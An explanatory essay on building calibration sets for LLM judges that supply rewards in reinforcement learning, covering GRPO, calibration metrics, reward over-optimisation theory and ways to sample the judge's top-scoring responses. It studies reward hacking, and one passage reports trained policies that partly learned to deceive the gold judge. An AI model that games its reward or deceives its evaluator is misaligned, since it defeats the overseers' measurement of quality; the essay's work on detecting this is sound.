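# Calibration sets for LLM judges used as reward models: how to sample them, and how their make-up affects the judge's reliability

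## What is a calibration set, and what does the judge do in training?

In reinforcement learning, a language model (the policy) produces responses, something scores them, and an algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. In mathematics and programming, software can score a response by comparing its final answer with the right one or by running tests. Most advice, explanation and writing can't be checked this way, so developers often have a second language model, the LLM judge, grade the responses, and they use its grade as the reward. A calibration set is a collection of responses whose quality someone has already determined. Developers use it to tune the judge and to find out how often, and in which direction, it errs.

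Suppose a team is training a model to answer patients' medical questions. An LLM judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. Physicians have marked a few hundred answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and these marked answers are the calibration set.

### The training loop

One round of training runs as follows.

1. The team takes a prompt from its collection, say a question from a 58-year-old who has felt tightness in his chest on the stairs for two weeks.
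2. The policy writes several answers to it, here four.
3. The judge scores each answer separately: 5, 7, 7 and 9.
4. An algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers like the last become more probable and answers like the first less so. The next round starts from the changed policy.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this loop for up to 1,200 steps, with eight answers per prompt and a judge that scored each answer from 0 to 9. In a run that long, the judge grades far more answers than a team of physicians could check.

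The algorithm in step 4 is often GRPO, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath project. GRPO compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. It takes an answer's reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The four answers above have a mean score of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so their advantages (A) are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If the judge had scored all four two points lower, the advantages would be the same. If it had given all four an 8, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. The second case is common. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and found that preferred responses often scored above 8 out of 10 and rejected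 ones only slightly lower, with frequent ties. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, so two answers with the same most likely score could still receive different final scores.

Developers usually also want the policy to stay near its starting model, which already writes fluent and mostly sensible text. The standard objective is therefore the expected reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the policy's answers. It is zero when the policy has not changed. Some teams drop the penalty, as Liu and colleagues did because it did not improve their results.

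The medical team wants answers that a careful panel of physicians with unlimited time would judge to be good. That true quality is the gold reward, which nobody can observe for every answer. The judge's score is the proxy reward. A rubric can make the proxy more explicit. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the judge checks each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If naming the right diagnosis has weight 5, recognising an emergency 4 and mentioning the usual treatment 1, an answer that does the first two earns 0.9. This reward is still a proxy, because an answer could meet all three criteria and frighten the patient out of seeking care.

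### Three jobs for one set

Teams first use a calibration set to choose the judge's instructions. They write several prompts or rubrics, run the judge with each on the labelled responses and keep the version that best matches the labels. Software can also do this search. In one method that *PromptOps* (2026) describes, a language model writes twelve candidate rubrics per round, and the method keeps whichever of these or the current rubric performs best on a shared batch of labelled examples. *SPLICE* (2026) used a similar search and scored each version of its rubric on 400 human-rated examples. Teams can also put labelled responses in the judge's prompt as worked examples. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did this with 20 annotated samples. Agreement with the annotators rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on the 10 remaining samples, but 10 samples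 are too few to establish a gain of that size.

A calibration set can also supply a map from raw scores to probabilities. A score of 8 has no fixed meaning until someone counts what share of the answers scoring 8 the physicians accepted. A common choice is a Platt fit, an S-shaped curve with two parameters. One sets how steeply the probability rises with the score, and the other sets where it passes one half. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested their own company's model. They fitted both parameters on 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems, all from models other than the policy, and then froze them throughout training. Isotonic regression, the usual alternative, assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it to map the scores of a jury of LLMs onto those of an expert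 panel. The map removed the jury's excess strictness, but it also shrank the apparent spread between the best and worst diagnosing models from 29% to 13%.

The labels for such a map can come from task outcomes instead of people. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a method for training models that use tools, the judge rates each subgoal from 0 to 3, and the map is based on how often tasks succeeded at each rating. If a rating of 2 leads to success about as often as a 3, the reward for a 2 goes up.

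Then there is the judge's error itself. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the error of a pass-or-fail judge with two rates: sensitivity, the share of acceptable answers it passes, and specificity, the share of unacceptable answers it fails. Once a calibration set has given estimates of both, the team can correct the judge's overall verdict on new answers:

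true share = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the medical judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and passes 60% of the policy's answers, the corrected pass rate is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. This correction applies to the average and can't be used to identify which passed answers were bad, but in training the policy is rewarded for each answer separately.

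Repeatability also matters in training, because GRPO's advantages are mostly noise if the judge's repeated scores for one response vary as much as its scores for different responses to the same prompt. *Thomson* (2026) scored the same response several times and, before training began, had domain experts assess responses to see whether differences in the judge's scores matched differences in quality.

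All of this assumes the labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when the human labels contain mistakes, the measured error is only disagreement with the annotator. If a physician skims and misses something, a judge that notices it will be counted as wrong.

Like a calibration set, a preference dataset holds labelled responses, but developers use it to train a reward model. They change the model's weights using a very large number of labels, commonly of the form "A is better than B". Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their judges on about 164,000 labelled examples and then measured agreement on a separate 738, which served as the calibration set. Agnihotri and Kapoor could use just 1,024 labels because they were fitting two numbers to a model that could already grade.

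A calibration set is made for one judge on one task, and its responses should resemble those the judge will meet there. A public benchmark holds prompts and responses fixed so that many judges can be compared on the same material. Size does not distinguish the two, and the same records can serve as both. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) used four benchmarks for judges and reward models, ranging from 350 comparisons (JudgeBench) to 2,985 (RewardBench). Li fitted calibration maps on half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half. But a map fitted on a benchmark's responses may not suit the different responses the policy will write.

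### What "reliable" can mean

People call a judge reliable in three senses: its verdicts agree with human labels, it ranks better responses above worse ones, or its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. A judge can be excellent in one sense and useless in another. In one example, physicians accepted four of ten answers from the medical calibration set. The judge gives the ten answers scores from 6 to 10, and the team interprets a score of 8 as an 80% chance that the answer is acceptable.

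| Judge's score | Answers | Accepted by physicians | Stated probability | Observed frequency | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.06 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels, and measuring it requires a cut-off score above which an answer counts as "acceptable". With a cut-off of 0.5, the judge accepts all ten answers and is correct on four of them, an accuracy of 40%. With a cut-off between 8 and 9, it is correct on all ten.

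AUROC measures how well the judge ranks acceptable answers above unacceptable ones. It is the fraction of all pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable answer in which the acceptable answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. The judge orders all 4 × 6 = 24 pairs here correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Coin-flipping would give 0.5 on average. Saturation lowers AUROC. If the judge had given an 8 to each of the seven answers it scored highest, 12 of the 24 pairs would be ties and its AUROC would drop to 0.75.

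Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of answers with similar stated probabilities, weighted by group size. The last column of the table adds up to an ECE of 0.46, which is very poor. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for an unacceptable one. Here it is 0.33, and lower is better.

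Now replace the judge with a rule that gives every answer a 40% chance, whatever it contains.

| | Judge | Constant 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (cut-off 0.5) | 40% | 60% |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ECE | 0.46 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The constant rule beats the judge on three of the four measures, but it is useless as a reward because it gives every answer in a group the same score. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but do not use it to choose between rewards. AUROC has the opposite weakness. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that raising all confidences by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged.

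A badly calibrated judge with a perfect ranking is the easier of the two to fix, because an increasing curve can correct its probabilities without changing the order. But ten labels are too few to fit that curve. The scores here separate good answers from bad ones completely, so the best-fitting Platt curve gets steeper without limit and approaches a step that gives every answer scoring above 8.5 a probability of 1 of being good, and every answer below it a probability of 0. Its ECE on these ten answers would be zero, but its probabilities for new answers shouldn't be trusted.

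The three senses also differ in real data. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a human rater on two versions of the same computer code. The judge and the rater ranked the versions in the same order, but the judge's quality gap was 2.8 times as large as the rater's. The comparison used only one rater and 20 pairs, which is too little data to show which gap was the right size.

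For training, the judge has to rank answers to the same question correctly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's scores correlated with true quality at 0.87 across all responses but at 0.70 within a prompt. Part of the first correlation comes from the judge recognising which questions are easy, and GRPO removes that part when it subtracts the group's mean score. Yes-or-no labels also can't show whether the judge ranks the acceptable answers correctly. If it had given a 10 to all four acceptable answers, its AUROC would still be 1, but its scores would no longer show the policy which of the four was best.

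### Who wrote the response, and who labelled it

"Human data" can mean that a person wrote the response or that a person graded it. These are independent, so there are four kinds of calibration example.

| | Human label | Model label |
|---|---|---|
| Model response | Physicians grade answers from a model. The inpatient study had 300 of these: an expert panel's scores of LLM diagnoses. | A stronger model grades answers from a model. Liu and colleagues labelled all their examples this way. |
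| Human response | Physicians grade answers that other physicians wrote. The inpatient study had 30: the panel's scores of diagnoses made on the ward. | A stronger model grades answers that physicians wrote. |

The response source determines which kinds of answer the judge is tested on, and the label source determines what counts as an error. A set of excellent physician-written answers fails if its labels are careless. A set of mediocre model answers fails even when carefully labelled, because the problem is the answers themselves, and more labelling would not help.

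### When the judge's score rises and quality falls

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This effect was familiar in language models but hard to quantify, because tracking true quality during training takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, and defined its score as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling (drawing n responses and keeping the one the proxy scores highest), and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

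The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose with it at first, flattened and then fell, which is reward over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed simple curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much real improvement the first steps bring, and β how quickly the proxy's errors offset it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed this curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

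Part of the mechanism is selection on noise. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus an independent random error with the same variance. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and for lucky errors, so half of the apparent gain is real. This kind of noise only slows the improvement. The gold score falls only if the errors get worse among the responses that the proxy rates highest, or if the policy finds features that the proxy wrongly rewards.

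Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A KL penalty acted like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given KL distance. Rescaling the proxy's scores, which the team did after the experiments, didn't change the best-of-n results because the same response still scored highest. Similarly, a Platt fit on a single judge's scores can make an 8 mean 80% without changing which response best-of-n picks.

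These were small models of the GPT-3 generation, and their proxies were trained reward models, whereas a modern judge often works from a prompt. Later studies have found the same pattern in other settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore raise the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%. Liu and colleagues saw the rise and fall again with LLM judges that gave a score without reasoning first. Judges that did reason produced policies with high gold scores, but those policies had partly learned to deceive the gold judge, so a gold reward that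 is itself a model can hide the failure it is meant to detect.

In all these experiments, optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were rare when training began, so a calibration set drawn at random from the starting model contains few of them. Zhang and colleagues showed, under simplifying assumptions, that the judge's errors on these rare, high-quality responses do the most damage.

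## Why do errors on the best responses matter most?

The boost that training gives a response grows exponentially with the judge's score, so a well-trained policy mostly writes responses that the judge scores near the top. The judge's mistakes on those responses largely determine how good the policy becomes, and its mistakes on low-scoring responses have little effect. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They describe it as being about the best responses, but strictly it concerns the highest-scoring responses, which may not be the best.

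### The theorem

The standard objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model answers prompt x with response y, r(x, y) is the judge's score, and π_r(y | x) is the response's probability under the optimal policy. For each prompt, the constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β weakens the penalty and lets the policy move further from the starting model. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the probability of a response scoring 0.9 rises by a factor of e (about 2.7) relative to that of one scoring 0.8, and by a factor of about 148 relative to that of one scoring 0.4.

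Zhang and colleagues also put true quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that the starting model's responses to a prompt are spread evenly along it. A response of quality 0.7 is better than 70% of the starting model's responses. A policy's average quality is therefore its win rate, the chance that its response beats one from the starting model.

An error map, f, turns a response's true quality into the judge's score. For a perfect judge, f(q) = q. The theorem requires f to preserve the distribution, which means that the scores must be spread evenly from 0 to 1 as well. Such a judge can put responses in the wrong order, but it can't bunch them together. Under these assumptions:

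KL = ((1/β − 1)e^(1/β) + 1) / (e^(1/β) − 1) − log β − log(e^(1/β) − 1)

win rate = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

In the second formula, u is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of a response with that score. The factor e^(u/β) is the extra weight training gives that response. The denominator is the total of these weights, so the win rate is a weighted average of true quality.

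The map f does not appear in the first formula. The KL divergence depends only on the distribution of the scores, which is the same for every judge the theorem allows. A good judge and a terrible one therefore move the policy equally far from its starting model, so a team can't tell them apart by watching the KL divergence.

### A worked example

The arithmetic in this example applies the formulas and does not come from the paper. Take β = 0.1, so that 1/β is 10 and e^10 is about 22,026. The KL divergence is

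(9 × 22,026 + 1)/22,025 + 2.303 − 10.000 = 1.30 nats,

where a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give. For comparison, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling by log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.31 for n = 9. So this is roughly as much optimisation as drawing nine responses and keeping the best.

If the judge is correct, f⁻¹(u) = u and the integral equals 1/(1 − e^(−10)) − 0.1, a win rate of 0.900. Of this win rate, 0.8973 comes from scores above one half and 0.0027 from scores below it.

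Now suppose the judge reverses the order of the top half, so that the best response scores 0.5 and a middling one scores 1. For scores above one half, f⁻¹(u) becomes 1.5 − u. These scores carry 0.9933 of the total weight, so they contribute 1.5 × 0.9933 − 0.8973 = 0.5926. Adding the bottom half's unchanged contribution of 0.0027 gives a win rate of 0.595.

If the judge reverses the bottom half instead, f⁻¹(u) is 0.5 − u for scores below one half. Their contribution to the win rate falls from 0.0027 to 0.5 × 0.0067 − 0.0027, or about 0.0006. The win rate is then 0.898, a loss of 0.002, compared with a loss of 0.305 for the same mistake in the top half. The top-half loss is larger by a factor of exactly e^5, or about 148, because each misplaced score in the top half is 0.5 higher than its counterpart in the bottom half.

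The table repeats the calculation for other values of β. In the last two columns, the judge ranks only the top 10% or 40% of responses correctly and reverses the order of the rest.

| β | KL (nats) | Correct judge | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed | Only top 10% correct | Only top 40% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.807 | 0.632 | 0.792 | 0.493 | 0.773 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.900 | 0.595 | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.893 |
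| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.950 | 0.550 | 0.950 | 0.842 | 0.950 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.980 | 0.520 | 0.980 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

Zhang and colleagues plotted exact curves of win rate against KL divergence for these kinds of judge. When the judge misranked the best responses, the win rate looked acceptable at small KL divergence but fell sharply as the divergence grew. The fourth column shows this fall, from 0.632 to 0.520, which is a small-scale example of reward over-optimisation. They also report that a judge that ranks only the top 10% correctly approaches the optimal curve at moderate KL divergence, and that ranking the top 40% correctly is near-optimal.

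The table supports the 40% result well, but the 10% result holds only with more optimisation than "moderate" might suggest. At 1.30 nats, the judge in the 10% case reaches only 0.642, little better than a judge that reverses the top half, and it comes close to the optimum only near 3 nats. This is because at β = 0.1 the trained policy still draws 37% of its responses from below the judge's top tenth.

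The assumption that quality is evenly spread matters less than it may seem. Measuring quality as a percentile makes the spread even automatically, though *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this is exact only when no responses tie. Aouad and colleagues instead assumed a bell curve, which has no upper limit, and showed that a KL divergence of K can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. If anything, a bell curve pushes the policy further into the tail than an even spread does. At 1.30 nats, the limit is 1.61 standard deviations, which puts the typical trained response at about the top 5% of the starting model's output, compared with the top 7% under an even spread. At 2.91 nats, the figures are 0.8% and 1.4%.

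Requiring the judge's scores to be evenly spread is a stronger condition. A judge that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 10 produces many ties, and a saturated judge does not meet the condition at all.

### High scores and high quality

The theorem also assumes that the judge's error depends only on true quality, so two equally good responses always get the same score. This isn't true of real judges. For example, if two medical answers are equally poor, a judge may overrate the one that sounds confident.

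The formula still holds if we replace f⁻¹(u) with the average true quality of all responses the judge scores u, because the optimal policy weights each response using only its score and starting probability. A poor response with a score of 0.95 therefore gets the same extra weight as an excellent one with the same score.

Suppose that at β = 0.1 the judge ranks responses correctly except that one in ten of its top tenth is really from the bottom tenth. These misplaced responses make up 1% of all responses, and they lower the win rate from 0.900 to about 0.843. If the judge instead reverses the order of the whole top tenth, the win rate falls only to 0.890, because even the worst response there is better than 90% of the starting model's output. In this example, ranking a few bad responses among the best lowers the win rate more than five times as much as reversing the order of the best ones,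 whereas Zhang and colleagues trace over-optimisation to judges that can't tell excellent responses from merely great ones.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives a starker case, in which the judge makes no errors on the best responses. True quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge errs only on responses whose quality lies between −1 and 1, where it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 that averages zero at every level of quality. As the score required for selection rises, the average true quality of the selected responses tends to 0, the starting model's average. Fewer than one in 500 responses scoring above 4 are truly that good, according to a calculation from these assumptions. The rest are ordinary responses with large positive errors, because ordinary responses are far more common.

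This judge would get a perfect mark on a calibration set of only excellent responses, and also on a check of its average error at each level of quality. The failure shows up only in the spread of its errors, or in the true quality of the responses it scores highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same effect by splitting the score into a true part and a spurious part. Training then multiplies a response's probability by an extra factor, which depends on how the spurious part varies among responses of the same true quality.

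A judge's errors do more harm when good responses are rare. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses best-of-n sampling with a judge that only passes or fails each response. As n grows, the chance that the selected response is good approaches the judge's precision, which is the share of passed responses that are good. Suppose that 10% of responses are good, and the judge passes half of these and 5% of the bad ones. Its precision is 0.050/0.095, or 53%. Halving the rate at which it passes bad responses would raise that to 69%, and so would passing every good response. If only 1% of responses are good, the original judge's precision is 9%.

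### From the ideal optimum to a real training run

The exact solution is where training would end with unlimited steps and a policy able to represent any distribution. A real run starts from a policy that produces mostly ordinary responses, and the policy can learn only from the responses it samples.

The difference is largest for rare responses. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model rarely writes bad responses, but the judge wrongly prefers them to the good ones. Suppose 1% of responses are bad and the judge scores them one point higher than the good ones. At β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a bad response by e^10, so 99.6% of the trained policy's responses are bad.

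Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, reach a milder conclusion by analysing how a simplified policy changes as it learns from one prompt in very small steps. They proved that if the judge is wrong only about responses the starting model rarely writes, the policy stays close to the one a correct judge would have produced. However, the proof covers a fixed length of training, and the errors must be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts, so it provides little assurance for long runs.

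The two results are compatible if we consider how often the policy's responses trigger the error. With eight responses per prompt, a type of response that makes up 1% of the output appears in about 8% of groups. If one such response gets the top score and the other seven tie, the effect is strong, because GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. *SWE-RM* (2025), which concerns judges for software engineering agents, similarly argues that a wrong attempt can dominate the update when it scores highest in its group. The next groups then contain more responses like it.

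Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, extended the theory to repeated updates. They compare a better response y⁺ with a worse one y⁻ after T steps:

log odds after T steps = starting log odds + Σ η_t × (true quality gap) + Σ η_t × (judge's error gap)

The odds are the probability of y⁺ divided by that of y⁻. The step size at step t is η_t, and each error is the judge's score minus the true quality. Suppose y⁺ is truly better by 0.10, but the judge's errors favour y⁻ by 0.15, so y⁻ scores 0.05 higher. If y⁺ is ten times as probable at the start, the log odds begin at 2.30, and y⁻ overtakes y⁺ only when the step sizes add up to 46. With a fixed judge, this sum corresponds to 1/β. At β = 0.1, where the sum is 10, y⁺ is still about six times as probable as y⁻. An error can therefore go unnoticed for most of a run and still make the worse response more probable by the end. What counts as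 a high score also changes during training, because the policy keeps changing.

Errors in the middle of the scale can matter too, although the exact solution does not show this. Shang and colleagues gave the best response a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre response was much more probable at the start, the policy first concentrated on it and stalled. When they wrongly scored the mediocre response −1, the policy went straight to the best one, and they proved that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily large. For the same reason, a judge that gives a poor but common response a middling score can delay learning even if it never ranks that response first.

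They then tested whether such distinctions help to choose a judge. They trained each of four small language models against 13 reward models, using another reward model as a proxy for true quality. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts every misranked pair as an error. Their version doesn't count a misranked pair if the worse response scored below the policy's average, since training makes such responses less likely anyway. This version usually predicted the gain in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting the pairs by how likely the policy was to write the responses did not consistently help. The theory identifies errors that can do harm, but a score based on it is still a weak guide to which judge will work best.

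### What this asks of a calibration set

Dandapanthula and colleagues connect the theory directly to the choice of responses to label. They consider a team that labels some responses, uses the labels to correct the judge and then trains against the corrected score. Compared with training on the true reward, the loss is at most

(1/2β) × coverage factor × variance of (true reward − corrected score)

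The variance is measured on the distribution from which the team drew its calibration responses. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between a response's probability under any policy that training could produce and its probability in that distribution. These policies range from the one that the corrected judge favours to the one that the true reward favours. In the example with 1% bad responses, a policy trained on the uncorrected judge writes bad responses 99.6% of the time, so the ratio is about 100 if the calibration responses come from the starting model. If half the calibration responses were bad, the ratio would be about 2. If the team instead samples 100 responses at random from the starting model, there is a 37% chance that it sees no bad ones, and the judge then looks perfect.

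The coverage factor spans both kinds of policy, so the calibration set needs responses chosen in two ways. It needs responses the judge scores highly, whatever their true quality, because training will make these common. It also needs excellent responses, whatever score the judge gives them. If the judge gives an excellent medical answer 0.5 and mediocre answers higher scores, labelling only the top-scoring answers will show that they are mediocre, but not that the judge underrated a better one.

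Training compares only responses to the same question, so a calibration set with one response to each of 300 questions can't show whether the judge ranks the top responses to a question correctly. The set needs several strong responses to the same question, with labels fine enough to separate them.

The set also needs some ordinary responses, because they are most of what the policy writes early in training. An error on a common response that scores above the current average affects learning from the first step. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives another reason to include them, since all the dangerous errors in its example are on ordinary responses.

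Other kinds of accuracy matter much less for training. It makes almost no difference how the judge ranks responses that it already scores far below the rest, provided that none of them is excellent. Overall leniency also makes almost no difference, because it cancels out of the exact solution, as it does in GRPO. But a team that wants to report what share of answers is acceptable must measure the judge's leniency on a representative sample.

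A representative sample is a poor fit for calibrating a judge used in training. Under the theorem's assumptions, when β is small, about 63% of the trained policy's responses get judge scores that only the top β share of the starting model's responses reach. A random sample of 300 responses from the starting model would contain about 30 with scores that high at β = 0.1, and about six at β = 0.02.

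## How far can sampling from the policy itself reach its best responses?

Random sampling reaches the policy's best responses very slowly. To find 50 responses in the top 1%, a team must expect to label about 5,000. At ten minutes per label, that would take a physician more than 800 hours. The medical team also needs several strong answers to the same question, and to find three in the top 1%, it must expect to label 300 answers to that question.

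Labelling accounts for nearly all of this cost. The policy can write 5,000 answers cheaply, so it makes sense to generate many and have physicians label only the promising ones. But the promising answers are hard to identify before anyone has labelled them.

### Best-of-n with a perfect ranker

The usual method is best-of-n sampling, in which a ranker picks the best of n responses and physicians label only that one. Suppose for now that the ranker makes no mistakes. The chosen response falls below the policy's quantile q only if all n responses do, which has probability qⁿ. Its expected quantile is therefore n/(n + 1), and the probability that it is in the policy's top 1% is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

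| n | Expected quantile of the winner | Chance that it is in the top 1% | Labels needed for 50 such responses | Responses generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 15% | 337 | 5,400 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 47% | 105 | 6,700 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 92% | 54 | 13,900 |

At n = 64, about 105 labels can replace 5,000, and the policy generates only a third more responses. Raising n to 256 halves the number of labels but doubles the number of responses. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes the same diminishing returns when best-of-n is used to improve answers for users. The team can also keep the runners-up, since the third-best of 256 responses has an expected quantile of 0.988. One large draw can therefore supply several strong answers to the same question.

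### When the judge under test does the ranking

A team with a perfect ranker would use it as the reward. The most readily available ranker is the judge that the set is supposed to calibrate, but if the team uses it, the judge's own errors determine which responses the physicians see.

Suppose ten of 1,000 answers are excellent. The judge gives its top score to six of the excellent answers and to 24 mediocre ones with a confident tone. The other four excellent answers are terse, and the judge gives them a 6. The physicians label the 30 top-scoring answers.

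| | All 1,000 answers | The 30 labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mediocre answers with the top score | 2.4% | 80% |
| Excellent answers with the top score | 6 of 10 | 6 of 6 |

The labelled set shows that the judge overrates a confident tone, and the team can correct that. But the judge also misses four in ten excellent answers, although on this set it appears to recognise them all. Because the set doesn't reveal the problem with terse answers, training would keep making such answers rarer.

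These 30 labels are still worth having, but they aren't a sample of the policy's best responses.

Statisticians call the upward error in a selected winner the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give its size when true values and errors both follow bell curves:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ_n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true quality, and κ_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16). If true quality and the judge's error each have a standard deviation of 1, then σ is 1.41 and half of the apparent gain is real, as with Gao and colleagues' proxies under equal noise. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 responses scores 2.5 points above the mean, but its true quality is only 1.25 points above the mean.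 A judge with no error would pick a response 1.77 points above the mean. If quality is normally distributed, a response 1.25 points above the mean is in the top 11%, and one 1.77 points above is in the top 4%.

Hu and Tang tested this statistical model on language models that rewrote their own instructions, scoring each instruction by its accuracy on a small set of tasks. With 16 tasks, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured advantage over the other candidates was real, depending on the setting, and the statistical model predicted these shares well. The candidates were instructions rather than responses, so the experiment supports the statistical model but doesn't measure how much an LLM judge's errors distort best-of-n selection. The result applies more directly to a team that picks a rubric by its agreement with a small calibration set, because that agreement will be inflated too.

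Real judges can do worse than the formula suggests. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common trend in which true quality under best-of-n rises and then falls as n grows. Past the peak, a larger n fills the calibration set with worse responses.

### Sampling every band of scores

To find underrated answers, the team has to label some that the judge scores low. The team can have the judge score a large pool, divide the pool into bands by score and draw the same number from each. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a check that used 15 answers from each of nine models, spread evenly over the judge's score levels. The judge almost never used the lowest level of one score, so that level was merged with the next. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for educational uses of language models, used 300 responses balanced across the score range to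 choose its judge, and three experts labelled each response.

The way the team draws the bands affects how many labels the highest-scoring responses get. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses bins of the judge's confidence that each hold the same number of responses. If the team split the scores into ten such bins and labelled equally many responses from each, the top tenth of responses would get a tenth of the labels, as in a random sample. Bands of equal width on the score scale do better, because a band of rare high scores gets as many labels as a band of common middling ones. If the judge is saturated, however, most of the pool falls in the top band, and equal-width bands fail unless the team first obtains finer scores.

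Even sampling from equal-width score bands is likely to find underrated answers only if they are reasonably common within their band. In the example, 30 random labels from the 970 lower-scoring answers have a 12% chance of including any of the four terse ones. If the judge gave a 6 to only 100 answers, including those four, 30 labels from that band would have a 77% chance. Sampling by band also gives a mix of answers that no policy produces, so the team must reweight the labels before it reports an average.

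### Ranking with a second judge

Another judge, preferably from a different model family, can rank the responses instead. If its errors are as large as the tested judge's but independent of them, its winners in the earlier example with n = 16 are still 1.25 points better than average, and the tested judge's average error on them is zero. The labels then show without bias how the tested judge scores good responses. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the tested judge overrates these winners by about 0.6 points, half as much as when it does the ranking itself.

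An independent second judge is hard to find, because two judges can easily share a preference for long or confident answers. A second judge from the policy's own family adds another risk, because models tend to favour their own family's output. *ELBench* avoided this by using a judge from a different family than any of the nine models it evaluated. I would use both judges' winners, because the tested judge's winners show what it overrates, and the second judge's winners include good responses that the tested judge may have missed.

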